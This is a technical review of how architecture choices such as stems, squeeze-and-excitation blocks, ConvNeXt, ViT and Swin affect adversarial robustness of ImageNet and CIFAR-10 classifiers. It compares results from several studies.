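The improved network gains 9.06 points in robust accuracy and 5.97 in clean accuracy. Depth and activation contribute most. The two stem changes gained 2.49 and 1.47 points when tested separately, but only 1.03 together in the deeper network. The separate gains of all the components add up to almost 13 points, more than the improved network gains, so their benefits partly overlap.

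Some changes that help individually do worse when combined. Peng and colleagues found three changes to the width of a ResNet-50 that reached 31.26%, 32.09% and 32.04% separately but only 31.04% together. A designer therefore can't simply combine the best setting from each ablation.

After longer adversarial training, the combined design raised ResNet-50's robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 34.96% to 44.14%, almost the same gain as in the short runs. It raised ResNet-101's from 39.78% to 46.26%. For a wide ResNet-101, accuracy rose from 42.00% to 48.94% while the parameter count fell from 127 million to 104 million.

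On CIFAR-10, the gains were usually between one and three points. The largest CIFAR-10 network, with 267 million parameters, gained 1.94 points under AutoAttack with standard adversarial training, 1.31 with a million extra generated images, and 0.38 with 50 million. Architecture may matter less when training data is plentiful, though a smaller network gained about 3.5 points both with and without the million extra images.

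### How far short training runs can be trusted

Results from a short training schedule can badly underestimate a network, as ConvNeXt-T shows. With the 15-epoch procedure in *Robust Principles*, it reached only 21.35% clean accuracy and 10.51% under PGD, about a third of ResNet-50's 30.43%. In Croce and Hein's 16-epoch runs, it beat ResNet-50 by almost ten points, and after 100 epochs it reached 46.2%. The two studies used somewhat different attacks and test images, but those differences can't explain a reversal this large.

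*Robust Principles* attributes the poor result to optimizers, learning rates and augmentation, since ConvNeXt and transformers usually train with AdamW, small learning rates and heavy augmentation. Croce and Hein used AdamW and started from weights trained on clean images. This suited ConvNeXt better, but their schedule was too short to bring out its full accuracy. After ordinary training, ConvNeXt-T reached 71.8% on their clean test images and ResNet-50 70.9%. In Liu and colleagues' 300-epoch runs, the gap was 3.2 points. A short run partly measures how quickly a design learns under one recipe, so a component that learns slowly can look harmful.

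When a stem with small filters or a very deep network collapses through catastrophic overfitting in single-step training, the cause may be the training attack rather than the design, and a few more attack steps might prevent the collapse. Croce and Hein's modified ResNet needed those extra steps to reach 44.0%.

The attacks used for testing are a smaller concern. Ten-step PGD overstates robust accuracy, but the combined ResNet-50 and the original both scored about four points lower under AutoAttack than under 100-step PGD, so the gap between them hardly changed. Croce and Hein ran only two of AutoAttack's four attacks, and adding the other two lowered their 100-epoch scores by at most 0.3 points.

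The longer runs confirm the benefit of whole designs but give little evidence about single components. *Robust Principles* reports long-training results on ImageNet only for networks with all the changes, and Croce and Hein trained just one intermediate design for 100 epochs. The penalties for the inverted bottleneck and for fewer activations were measured only in short runs. Testing them properly would require training a ConvNeXt with three activations per block, or with an ordinary bottleneck, for 100 epochs against a multi-step attack.

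## Do squeeze-and-excitation blocks make a CNN more robust?

Squeeze-and-excitation (SE) blocks let a CNN use information from the whole image with little extra computation, and they usually raise its clean accuracy. Their effect on robustness is less certain. In adversarially trained ResNets on ImageNet, one group measured a gain of two points in robust accuracy, and another measured losses of one to four. There is little evidence on shifted images, and most of it is indirect.

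### How the block works

A convolution filter covers only a small window, so an ordinary layer can't use information from the whole image to weight its channels. *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2017) introduced the SE block to supply that information. Networks with these blocks won the 2017 ImageNet competition.

The block takes a feature map with C channels on a grid of H×W positions. Let u_c(i, j) be the value of channel c at row i and column j. The "squeeze" step is global average pooling, which reduces each channel to its average:

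z_c = [sum of u_c(i, j) over all positions] ÷ (H × W)

The "excitation" step passes the C averages through two small fully connected layers:

s = sigmoid(W₂ ReLU(W₁ z))

W₁ reduces the C averages to C/r numbers, and W₂ expands them back to C. The reduction ratio r sets how narrow the middle is. The sigmoid turns each result into a number between 0 and 1, the channel's gate. Finally, the block multiplies every value in a channel by that channel's gate:

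x_c(i, j) = s_c × u_c(i, j)

A channel with a gate of 0.9 keeps 90% of its strength at every position, while one with a gate of 0.1 keeps 10%. In a ResNet, this rescaling happens just before the residual block adds its input to the result.

W₁ and W₂ each have C × C/r weights, so an SE block adds 2C²/r weights, ignoring bias terms. In the first stage of SE-ResNet-50, C is 256 and r is 16, which gives 2 × 256 × 16 = 8,192 weights, compared with 69,632 in the three convolutions of the same residual block. Over the whole network, SE blocks add about 2.5 million parameters, or a tenth of ResNet-50's total, but only 0.26% more computation.

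The position of the SE block also affects its size. After the 3×3 convolution, which has only 64 channels in the first stage, an SE block with r = 4 needs 2 × 64 × 16 = 2,048 weights. That is a quarter as many as in the original design, even though r is four times smaller.

### How it resembles attention

Hu and colleagues describe the SE block as a kind of self-attention over channels. Like attention, and unlike the token mixing in MLP-Mixer, it computes new weights for each image using information from the whole image.

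For each position, self-attention computes how much information to draw from the other positions. With 196 patches, one set of attention weights has 196 × 196 = 38,416 entries. An SE block in the first stage of SE-ResNet-50 produces only 256 gates, and each applies to the whole grid. The block loses location because it averages each channel over the grid, so a wheel in the corner and a wheel in the centre produce about the same average. Each position's attention weights also sum to one, so raising one lowers the others, whereas Hu and colleagues gave each SE gate its own sigmoid so that the block could emphasize many channels at once.

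The gates should be steadier under sensor noise than under fog or attack, because they depend on averages over the grid. On a 56×56 grid, averaging makes the standard deviation of independent noise at each position √3,136 = 56 times smaller. Fog or a change in contrast can shift many positions in the same direction, which also shifts the average, and an attacker can coordinate changes to do the same. This is only an expectation from the arithmetic, and earlier ReLU layers weaken it, because cutting off negative values turns some of the noise into an upward shift.

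### Conflicting results on CIFAR-10

In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lu and colleagues added SE blocks to a large bottleneck ResNet for CIFAR-10. They trained it with TRADES, a form of adversarial training whose loss balances clean accuracy against robustness. The attacks could change each colour value by up to 8/255.

| Version | Parameters (millions) | Clean (%) | 20-step PGD (%) | C&W (%) |
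|---|---|---|---|---|
| No SE | 265 | 85.47 | 57.49 | 55.07 |
| Plain SE, r = 16 | 296 | 84.56 | 56.87 | 54.52 |
| SE after the 3×3 convolution | 273 | 85.26 | 57.10 | 54.77 |
| SE before the block | 293 | 85.81 | 57.31 | 55.32 |
| SE with an extra skip connection, r = 16 | 296 | 85.75 | 57.86 | 55.95 |
| SE with an extra skip connection, r = 64 | 273 | 85.61 | 57.77 | 56.05 |

Plain SE lowered accuracy under PGD by 0.6 points. Over repeated runs, the network without SE had a standard deviation of about 0.2 points under PGD and 0.1 under C&W, so the loss is probably real but small. Placing SE before the block changed accuracy under PGD by no more than the variation between runs and raised it slightly under C&W.

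Huang and colleagues suspect that the gates suppress or amplify some channels too strongly. Their remedy is a skip connection around the SE block, which adds the unscaled channel to the rescaled one:

u_c + s_c × u_c = (1 + s_c) × u_c

A plain gate can come close to zero and switch a channel off. With the skip connection, the multiplier lies between 1 and 2, so the gates can change the relative strength of two channels by at most a factor of two. This version gained 0.3 to 0.5 points under PGD and 0.5 to 1.0 under C&W, depending on r. The result fits the paper's explanation, but the paper did not show that the plain gates took extreme values.

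In *Robust Principles*, Peng and colleagues blamed the reduction ratio instead, because the earlier study had tested plain SE only at r = 16. They trained a Wide-ResNet with about 27 million parameters on CIFAR-10, using standard adversarial training, and varied r:

| Reduction ratio | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) | 20-step PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No SE | 83.82 | 48.38 | 52.64 |
| 2 | 86.95 | 49.14 | 53.48 |
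| 4 | 86.75 | 49.13 | 53.52 |
| 8 | 86.48 | 49.11 | 53.39 |
| 16 | 84.97 | 48.89 | 53.04 |
| 32 | 83.61 | 48.20 | 52.24 |
| 64 | 82.90 | 47.44 | 51.43 |

Robust accuracy barely changes as the reduction ratio r rises from 2 to 8, then falls at higher ratios. Peng and colleagues write that SE becomes harmful when r exceeds 32, but their figures already show a slight loss at r = 32. Small ratios raise clean accuracy by about 3 points and robust accuracy by about 0.8 points. The trend is the same under AutoAttack and PGD, so the robustness gains do not seem to come from SE blocks making PGD less effective.

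The sweep shows that the ratio matters, but it doesn't resolve the conflict, because at r = 16 SE raised robust accuracy by about half a point in this network and lowered it by about the same amount in the other.

The parameter counts in the first table suggest that Huang and colleagues had already tested r = 4, the ratio that Peng and colleagues recommend. Plain SE at r = 16 adds 31 million parameters. The 3×3 convolution has a quarter as many channels as the block's output, so an SE block there should add only about 2 million at the same ratio. The version with SE in that position adds 8 million, which fits r = 4, and its accuracy under PGD still fell by 0.4 points. The two studies also differ in training loss, block type and network size, any of which might matter.

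Peng and colleagues consider the extra skip connection unnecessary when the reduction ratio r is small, but it may still be useful when r is large. At r = 64, the version with the skip connection gained 0.3 points under PGD, while the plain block in the sweep lost 1.2 points. The larger ratio also saves 23 million parameters in Huang and colleagues' network.

### Conflicting results on ImageNet

Peng and colleagues ran the CIFAR-10 sweep to explain why SE had helped in their earlier ImageNet test but not in Huang and colleagues' network. In the ImageNet test, they placed SE blocks with r = 4 directly after each 3×3 convolution of a ResNet-50 and trained the network adversarially for 15 epochs, as in their other component tests.

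| Network | Clean (%) | PGD at 2/255 (%) | PGD at 4/255 (%) | PGD at 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.05 | 42.81 | 30.59 | 12.62 |
| ResNet-50 with SE | 57.83 | 45.09 | 32.64 | 14.01 |

SE blocks gained 2.05 points at attack strength 4/255, and the standard deviation for the plain ResNet-50 was 0.15. They also helped at the other two attack strengths. The blocks add only about 0.6 million parameters to a network of 26 million, so extra capacity probably explains little of the improvement. SE still added robustness when combined with a deeper network and a better stem, though somewhat less.

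The same study offers indirect support by comparing two CNN families, RegNetX and RegNetY, which is a version of RegNetX with SE blocks. Among networks of about 40 million parameters, RegNetY reached 40.15% accuracy under PGD at 4/255 and RegNetX reached 36.89%. In a smaller pair, RegNetY led by one point but had 19 million parameters, compared with 15 million for RegNetX. The two families also differ in the depth and width of their stages, so SE may not account for the whole lead.

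Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *EasyRobust*, a software toolkit for training and testing robust networks. They trained their CNNs adversarially for 90 epochs and ran AutoAttack at 4/255 on 5,000 test images. They trained their ViT for 300 epochs, with the AdamW optimizer and stronger augmentation.

| Network | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 65.1 | 34.9 |
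| SE-ResNet-50 | 66.7 | 33.6 |
| ResNet-101 | 69.5 | 41.0 |
| SE-ResNet-101 | 71.1 | 37.2 |
| ViT-S/16 | 66.4 | 39.2 |

SE raised clean accuracy by 1.6 points in both ResNets but lowered robust accuracy by 1.3 points in the smaller one and 3.9 in the larger. With 5,000 images, each robust accuracy has a sampling error of about 0.7 points, so the smaller loss could be chance. The larger loss is too big to be explained by sampling error, but each network was trained only once, so it could still reflect variation between training runs. SE widened the smaller ResNet's robustness gap to ViT-S from 4.3 points to 5.6.

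Differences in SE block design may explain part of the disagreement. The original SE-ResNet uses a reduction ratio of r = 16 and places the block after the last convolution, which has four times as many channels as the earlier ones. If Mao and colleagues used that version, they tested a quite different block from the one that helped in *Robust Principles*. But r = 16 still helped slightly in the CIFAR-10 sweep, so the ratio alone probably does not explain a loss of nearly four points.

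Training length could also matter, since an advantage after 15 epochs can shrink or reverse after 90. The longer runs in *Robust Principles* don't settle this, because their networks combine SE with a new stem, different proportions and SiLU. The choice of attack is a less likely cause, since PGD and AutoAttack led to the same conclusion about SE on CIFAR-10.

A CNN with SE blocks can be robust. Mao and colleagues' EfficientNet-B0, which contains them and has about 5 million parameters, reached 35.1% under AutoAttack, about as high as the much larger ResNet-50. However, EfficientNets also use SiLU, which improves robustness by itself. For a ResNet, SE with r = 4 after the 3×3 convolution has the best support, but the evidence comes from short training runs. Training both versions of the block for 90 epochs would show whether the gain lasts.

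### Shifted images

Benchmarks of shifted images provide little evidence about SE blocks because the networks that contain them usually also differ from a ResNet in other ways. Tang and colleagues matched training recipes across models more closely than most studies do, but none of their 49 architectures is an SE-ResNet. Their CNNs with SE blocks are EfficientNets and MobileNetV3s, which also use depthwise convolutions, inverted bottlenecks and smoother activations.

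None of these networks ranks in the top five on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-P, ImageNet-A or ImageNet-O. The leaders on ImageNet-C are large CNNs without SE blocks, such as ResNeXt-101 and ResNet-152. Size may explain their lead over the EfficientNets and MobileNets, which are designed to be small. EfficientNet-B4 came first on ImageNet-S, which measures robustness to differences in image decoding and resizing software. The comparison does not separate the effect of SE from that of the other components.

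Mao and colleagues also tested networks on corrupted images, renditions, sketches and stylized images, but included no SE-ResNet. Their ResNet-50s differ mainly in augmentation and training method, so the results cannot show what SE would add.

Taori and colleagues found that most ordinary CNNs, including EfficientNets, perform on natural shifts about as well as their clean accuracy predicts. SE blocks raise clean accuracy, so they should, as a rough guess, bring a similar improvement on naturally shifted images but add little effective robustness. Hu and colleagues report that SE-ResNet-50 approaches the clean accuracy of ResNet-101. In Bai and colleagues' tests, a ResNet-101 that matched DeiT-S on clean images had an ImageNet-C error three points higher. If an SE-ResNet-50 behaves like that ResNet-101, SE blocks would narrow the gap to DeiT-S on corrupted images but not close it.

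Some CNNs without SE blocks, including ConvNeXt-T and the Robust-ResNets, match DeiT-S on corrupted images. SE blocks are therefore not necessary for closing the gap, though they might still improve those networks. A direct test would be to train a ResNet-50 and an SE-ResNet-50 with the same modern recipe and compare them, along with a ViT of similar clean accuracy, on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

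## How do ConvNeXt and vision transformers compare once both are trained against attacks?

ConvNeXt and the plain ViT reach similar robust accuracy on ImageNet after the same long adversarial training. At about 88 million parameters each, ConvNeXt leads by roughly 1.5 points against the kind of attack used in training, while the ViT leads by seven to nine points against two kinds not used in training. Model size and training data together make a larger difference than either gap.

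### Three networks with two stems

The ablations on ResNets did not show how robust a complete modern network can become with a training recipe that suits it. Singh and colleagues tested this with three networks of similar size: ConvNeXt-T, ViT-S and Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, a ConvNeXt variant that keeps its feature grid the same size throughout, as a ViT does. The last two differ mainly in whether they use attention or depthwise convolutions, so comparing them nearly isolates the effect of attention.

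Each network came in two versions, one with its usual patchify stem and one with a convolutional stem. The ViT and the isotropic network use the standard four-layer convolutional stem. ConvNeXt shrinks the image only fourfold before its first block, so its convolutional stem has two layers. Switching to the convolutional stem adds 2.9% to ConvNeXt-T's computation and 8.1% to ViT-S's.

All training used l-infinity attacks with a limit of 4/255 and two attack steps. Singh and colleagues then ran the full AutoAttack on 5,000 images, with their standard limits for l-infinity, l2 and l1 attacks. Each score has a sampling error of about 0.7 points.

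### Where the gain comes from

The table gives accuracy under l-infinity attack as the recipe improves. "Patch" and "conv" stand for the two stems.

| Recipe (each row keeps the changes above it) | ConvNeXt-T, patch (%) | ConvNeXt-T, conv (%) | Isotropic, patch (%) | Isotropic, conv (%) | ViT-S, patch (%) | ViT-S, conv (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights, random crops, 50 epochs | 37.1 | 37.6 | 31.7 | 33.5 | 31.8 | 34.4 |
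| Start from a network trained on clean images | 41.6 | 42.2 | 38.9 | 41.8 | 39.1 | 44.3 |
| Heavy augmentation | 46.5 | 47.5 | 38.5 | 42.1 | 39.2 | 44.0 |
| 300 epochs | 48.6 | 49.5 | 44.2 | 45.9 | 44.0 | 48.1 |

ConvNeXt-T with its usual stem gains 11.5 points without any change to the architecture, of which 4.5 come from clean pre-training, 4.9 from heavy augmentation and 2.1 from longer training. The convolutional stem adds 0.5 to 1.0 points to ConvNeXt-T in each row. For ViT-S, it adds 2.6 points in the first row and 4.1 in the last.

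Clean pre-training helps because adversarial training on ImageNet is a hard optimization problem, and some runs fail completely. A network trained on clean images at least starts with a low loss. Nobody had published weights for the versions with a convolutional stem, so Singh and colleagues combined a randomly initialized stem with published weights for the other layers and trained the result on clean images for 100 epochs.

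The gain from augmentation depends on starting from pre-trained weights. Bai and colleagues had found that adversarial training of DeiT-S failed under strong augmentation unless they phased it in. When Singh and colleagues trained ConvNeXt from random weights with heavy augmentation, training failed too. With pre-trained weights, they could use RandAugment, MixUp, CutMix and random erasing from the first epoch. The two networks with a constant grid gained almost nothing from the augmentation in 50 epochs, so they may need longer to learn from harder images.

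Better pre-training weights brought no further gain. Starting from networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21k changed l-infinity accuracy by between −0.4 and +0.2 points.

Stronger attacks during training explain little of the improvement. After 50 epochs, ConvNeXt-T with the convolutional stem reached 46.4% with one attack step and 47.5% with two. A third step added 0.7 points to the 300-epoch version. An earlier ConvNeXt-T from another group reached 44.4% after 110 epochs of one-step training, which takes 110 × 2 = 220 passes through the network per image. With the same patchify stem, the 50-epoch, two-step version reached 46.5% in 50 × 3 = 150 passes, not counting clean pre-training.

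### Staged grids or attention?

With patchify stems and the full recipe, the isotropic ConvNeXt and ViT-S are nearly identical on every test:

| Network (patchify stem, 300 epochs) | Clean (%) | l-infinity (%) | l2 (%) | l1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 69.0 | 44.2 | 36.6 | 14.9 |
| ViT-S | 69.2 | 44.0 | 37.5 | 15.1 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 72.4 | 48.6 | 38.0 | 14.9 |

Replacing attention with convolution made no measurable difference here, so ConvNeXt-T's lead of more than four points probably comes from its staged layout and smaller patches. However, a convolutional stem brings ViT-S to within 1.4 points of ConvNeXt-T and 2.2 points above the isotropic ConvNeXt, so attention may have an advantage that does not show up with a patchify stem.

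Swin also fits the layout explanation, because it combines attention with a staged grid. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B in the same way for 300 epochs. Swin-B reached 56.2% and ConvNeXt-B reached 55.8% on the same 5,000 images.

### Why other attacks can still succeed

The l2 and l1 limits allow larger changes to fewer colour values than the l-infinity limit does. An l2 attacker with a limit of 2 who spreads the change evenly over n values can move each by 2/√n. This exceeds the 4/255 used in training only if

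n < (2 × 255 ÷ 4)² ≈ 16,256

which is about 11% of the 150,528 values in the image. An l1 attacker with a limit of 75 can move each of n values by 75/n, which exceeds 4/255 only if n is below about 4,780, or 3% of the image. The unfamiliar attacks are therefore the concentrated ones, and a network's l2 and l1 scores partly measure how well it copes with strong changes in a small part of the image.

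The convolutional stem has its largest effect on these scores. The figures below are for ConvNeXt-T at the same four stages of the recipe.

| Recipe | l2, patch stem (%) | l2, conv stem (%) | l1, patch stem (%) | l1, conv stem (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 28.9 | 40.2 | 8.8 | 18.6 |
| Clean pre-training | 42.4 | 42.4 | 18.9 | 19.7 |
| Heavy augmentation | 38.1 | 47.8 | 14.9 | 24.6 |
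| 300 epochs | 38.0 | 48.4 | 14.9 | 24.5 |

When training starts from random weights, the new stem adds 11.3 points against l2 attacks and 0.5 against l-infinity attacks. With clean pre-training, the patchify version reaches the same l2 accuracy as the version with the new stem. Heavy augmentation then lowers the l2 accuracy of the patchify version and raises that of the version with the new stem. The stem's benefit thus depends on the training recipe, and Singh and colleagues leave the reason as an open question.

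### What in the stem matters

Croce and Hein had suggested that a patchify stem helps against l2 attacks because each output depends on a small separate group of colour values. The convolutional stem has overlapping filters and does better still. Singh and colleagues compared several stems in ConvNeXt-T, each with 50 epochs of adversarial training:

| Stem | l-infinity (%) | l2 (%) | l1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
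| 4×4 patches | 46.5 | 38.1 | 14.9 |
| One 7×7 convolution, stride 4 | 46.6 | 38.4 | 17.6 |
| 7×7, then 3×3, both stride 2 | 47.6 | 38.8 | 18.7 |
| 5×5, then 3×3, both stride 2 | 47.4 | 44.2 | 21.2 |
| 3×3, then 3×3, both stride 2 | 46.2 | 47.8 | 27.7 |

Among the two-layer stems, l2 and l1 accuracy rise as the first filter gets smaller. This partly supports Croce and Hein's idea, since a 3×3 window covers 27 colour values and a 7×7 window covers 147. But a 4×4 patch, which covers 48 values, does worse than a 5×5 filter, which covers 75, so window size can't fully explain the results.

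The table probably exaggerates the effect of filter size, because the new stems started from random weights in front of pre-trained blocks. When Singh and colleagues first trained the 5×5 and 3×3 versions to similar clean accuracy, the difference became negligible.

Large filters did not do the same harm in ViT-S. A stem that shrinks the image sixteenfold with two 7×7 convolutions, followed by two more convolutions, reached 45.8% accuracy under l2 attacks and 33.2% under l1 attacks. The standard four-layer stem reached 46.3% and 27.0%, and the patchify stem 37.4% and 16.5%. But under l-infinity attacks, the large-filter stem scored 39.3%, the same as the patchify stem, while the standard stem scored 43.3%. For the ViT, the l-infinity gain seems to come from shrinking the image gradually, while having several convolutions seems to be enough for the l2 and l1 gains.

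The large l2 gain also fades as the networks grow. After 50 epochs with heavy augmentation, the convolutional stem adds the following:

| Network | Gain, l-infinity (points) | Gain, l2 (points) | Gain, l1 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 1.0 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 0.1 | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| ViT-S | 4.8 | 9.8 | 9.7 |
| ViT-M | 1.6 | 1.5 | −1.1 |
| ViT-B | 2.6 | 2.2 | −1.9 |

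In ConvNeXt-B, whose convolutional stem has a third layer, the l-infinity gain is 0.04 points. Singh and colleagues also tried the reverse change, replacing the convolutional stem with patches in InternImage-T, a CNN whose filters can shift their sampling points to fit the image. Its l-infinity accuracy stayed at 47.0%, and its l2 accuracy fell only from 48.5% to 47.2%. The convolutional stem improves a small ConvNeXt or ViT with little overhead, but it helps a network of 90 million parameters much less.

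### The large models

The next table shows the strongest models with just under 90 million parameters trained on ImageNet alone. The first three are from Singh and colleagues, and the other two are from Liu, Dong and colleagues.

| Model | Epochs | Attack steps in training | Clean (%) | l-infinity (%) | l2 (%) | l1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, conv stem | 250 | 2 | 76.30 | 54.66 | 56.30 | 32.06 |
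| ConvNeXt-B, conv stem | 250 | 2 | 75.90 | 56.14 | 49.12 | 23.34 |
| ConvNeXt-B, conv stem | 250 | 3 | 75.18 | 56.28 | 49.40 | 23.60 |
| ConvNeXt-B, patch stem | 300 | 3 | 76.02 | 55.82 | 44.68 | 21.23 |
| Swin-B | 300 | 3 | 76.16 | 56.16 | 47.86 | 23.91 |

The best ConvNeXt-B leads ViT-B by 1.6 points under l-infinity attacks, but it was trained with three attack steps and ViT-B with two. When both are trained with two steps, the lead is 1.5 points, or 74 images out of 5,000. Swin-B classifies six fewer images correctly than the best ConvNeXt-B, a negligible difference. The CNN, the hierarchical transformer and the plain ViT are therefore within two points of one another on the attack used in training.

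ViT-B leads ConvNeXt by 7.2 points under l2 attacks and 8.7 under l1 attacks when the number of attack steps matches. It is also more accurate under l2 attacks than under the l-infinity attacks it was trained against. Someone who can't predict the attacker's threat model has a good reason to prefer ViT-B.

Attention alone does not explain the ViT's advantage, because Swin-B also uses attention and its l2 and l1 scores are close to ConvNeXt's. The ViT's constant grid is a more likely cause. The isotropic ConvNeXt-S with a convolutional stem gives some support for this, scoring 3.6 points below ConvNeXt-T under l-infinity attacks but 3.3 points above it under l1 attacks. Nobody has tested an isotropic ConvNeXt at the size where the ViT's lead is largest in these experiments.

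The ViT also takes longer to train. After 50 epochs, ConvNeXt-B was 4.3 points ahead of ViT-B when both used patchify stems and 1.8 points ahead when both used convolutional stems. A comparison after a short training schedule will tend to favour ConvNeXt. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this for smaller models, calling ConvNeXt much easier to train.

The l-infinity ranking holds for larger perturbations. Singh and colleagues trained some of their models for another 25 epochs with a limit of 8/255. ConvNeXt-B then reached 33.2% at that limit, ConvNeXt-T 29.6% and ViT-S 28.2%, all with convolutional stems. A ResNet-50 that another group trained at 8/255 from the start reached 19.7%.

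### Larger images at test time

Both families are more robust when the test images are somewhat larger than the training images. This is surprising, because an l-infinity attacker can change 31% more values in a 256×256 image than in a 224×224 one. The scores below are for ConvNeXt-B with the convolutional stem, which was trained only on 224-pixel images.

| Attack limit | 224 pixels (%) | 256 pixels (%) | 288 pixels (%) | 320 pixels (%) |
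|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 75.9 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 77.2 |
| 2/255 | 66.9 | 67.9 | 68.6 | 68.4 |
| 4/255 | 56.1 | 57.3 | 57.2 | 56.6 |
| 8/255 | 30.4 | 31.0 | 29.8 | 27.9 |

At a perturbation limit of 4/255, testing at 256 pixels gains ConvNeXt 1.2 points and ViT-B 1.1. At small limits, the benefit of a sharper image outweighs the attacker's extra freedom, but at 8/255 the gain disappears by 288 pixels. One likely reason clean accuracy rises is that random crops enlarge the objects in training images, so a larger test image brings objects closer to the size the network has learned.

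If the l2 limit stays at 2 while the image grows, the attacker has to spread the same total change over more values, which weakens the attack. When Singh and colleagues raised the limit in proportion to the image's side length, the gains from larger images became marginal. Scores at a fixed l2 or l1 limit are therefore comparable only between models tested at the same image size.

### Adversarial training on a billion images

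In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) raised the amount of training data by three orders of magnitude. Adversarial training at that scale would normally take too much computation, since every attack step requires another pass through the network. Their method, AdvXL, does most of the training on small 112×112 images with a one-step attack, then a short stage on 224×224 images with a three-step attack. For a ViT-B on ImageNet, using the small images cut the computation of the first stage to a quarter and lowered robust accuracy by 2.0 points, from 54.5% to 52.5%.

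Web images come with captions instead of category labels, so AdvXL trains the network to match each attacked image with its caption, using a pretrained text encoder that stays fixed. The captions for the 1,000 ImageNet categories then serve as the classifier.

Wang, Li and colleagues increased model size, data and training length in turn. The table's scores are for a 20-step PGD attack at 4/255, which is weaker than AutoAttack. The third column counts the images processed in the first stage, including repeats.

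| Model | Data | Images processed (millions) | Clean (%) | PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 256 | 73.0 | 52.5 |
| ViT-L | ImageNet | 256 | 74.8 | 54.7 |
| ViT-H | ImageNet | 256 | 76.5 | 54.9 |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21k added | 256 | 75.8 | 56.1 |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21k added | 789 | 77.2 | 58.3 |
| ViT-H | ImageNet-21k added | 789 | 79.0 | 60.5 |
| ViT-L | 400 million web images added | 2,560 | 80.5 | 62.2 |
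| ViT-H | 1.3 billion web images added | 5,120 | 83.3 | 68.2 |

Moving from ViT-L to the larger ViT-H adds only 0.2 points when training on ImageNet alone, but 2.2 points when ImageNet-21k is included. Adding ImageNet-21k to ViT-L's training gained 1.4 points even with the same number of processed images, so greater variety helps. Singh and colleagues had seen no benefit from ImageNet-21k, but they used it only for clean pre-training. The extra images seem to improve robustness when the network is also adversarially trained on them.

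In the same study, ConvNeXt-B scored 54.2% on ImageNet and ViT-B 52.5%, a lead close to the one Singh and colleagues measured. With 400 million web images added to the training data, ViT-L scored 62.2% and ConvNeXt-L 58.5%. Wang, Li and colleagues conclude that ConvNeXt's advantage diminishes with scale, but the second pair is not well matched, because ViT-L has about 300 million parameters and ConvNeXt-L about 200 million.

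The small images may also have held ConvNeXt back. ConvNeXt reduces each side of the image 32-fold, so a 112-pixel image ends up as a grid of only three positions per side, smaller than the network's 7×7 kernels. Wang, Li and colleagues could not train Swin on such small images for a similar reason. A ConvNeXt of ViT-L's size, trained on full-sized web images, would be a fairer test.

### Does the choice of family still matter?

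For robustness to the attack used in training, data and scale now matter more than the choice between ConvNeXt and a transformer. These were the leading ImageNet models under AutoAttack at 4/255 in Wang, Li and colleagues' 2024 comparison, which uses the RobustBench test images:

| Model | Training data | Clean (%) | l-infinity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-g | ImageNet and 1.3 billion web images | 83.9 | 71.0 |
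| ViT-H | ImageNet and 1.3 billion web images | 83.9 | 69.8 |
| Swin-L | ImageNet | 78.9 | 59.6 |
| ConvNeXt-L, conv stem, 320-pixel test images | ImageNet | 78.2 | 59.4 |
| ConvNeXt-L, patch stem | ImageNet | 78.0 | 58.5 |

This ranking dates from 2024, and later models may have changed it. ViT-g has about a billion parameters, five times as many as Swin-L, and took 12 times as much computation to train. Its lead of 11.4 points is many times larger than the gap between the best Swin and the best ConvNeXt. The result does not show that only a ViT could reach that score, because the comparison did not include a ConvNeXt trained on a billion images.

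ViT-g also reached 70.4% under l2 attacks and 46.7% under l1 attacks. These scores are not comparable with ConvNeXt-B's 49.4% and 23.6%, because AdvXL's last training stage for ViT-g used 336-pixel images, presumably also the test size, while the attack limits stayed at 2 for l2 and 75 for l1. When ConvNeXt-L's test images grew from 224 to 320 pixels, its l2 accuracy rose from 47.0% to 56.2% and its l1 accuracy from 22.2% to 33.8%. ViT-g's l2 score is 14.2 points above ConvNeXt-L's at 320 pixels. Wang, Li and colleagues have released ViT-g's weights, so other groups can retest it at any image size.

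CNNs still led on small images. In a version of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking whose top entries date from 2024, a very large Wide-ResNet ranks first with 73.7% robust accuracy. The 300 million additional synthetic images it trained on also contributed much to that result. The second entry adds an operation to the same kind of network after training. It scored 75.3% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but a stronger attack adapted to the new operation reduced its accuracy to 73.1%. Differences of a point or two at the top of such a ranking can therefore depend on how thoroughly each model has been attacked.

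### When training data is scarce

Most users adapt an existing network to their own small dataset, where the choice of family seems to matter more. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) fine-tuned 40 pre-trained networks with up to 90 million parameters on six small datasets, including aircraft, flowers, cars and satellite images. It trained each network against ten-step l-infinity attacks, using either standard adversarial training or TRADES, and tested on clean images, common corruptions and AutoAttack with l-infinity, l2 and l1 limits.

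After 50 epochs of fine-tuning all layers, a ConvNeXt-B with ordinary ImageNet-21k pre-training and TRADES ranked first out of 80 combinations, with an average accuracy of 66% over the six datasets and five tests. CoAtNet-2, which combines convolution and attention, took the next two places. A convolutional network came first on every dataset. Compared with standard adversarial training, TRADES improved results for convolutional and hybrid networks but made no difference on average for attention-based networks.

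Part of ConvNeXt's success may come from better classification in general, since two of the ranking's five tests use clean or corrupted images. The study also tuned each network's settings within a fixed computing budget, which can mean fewer trials for networks that need more computing to tune. It tested nothing beyond the size at which ViTs just begin to benefit from more data.

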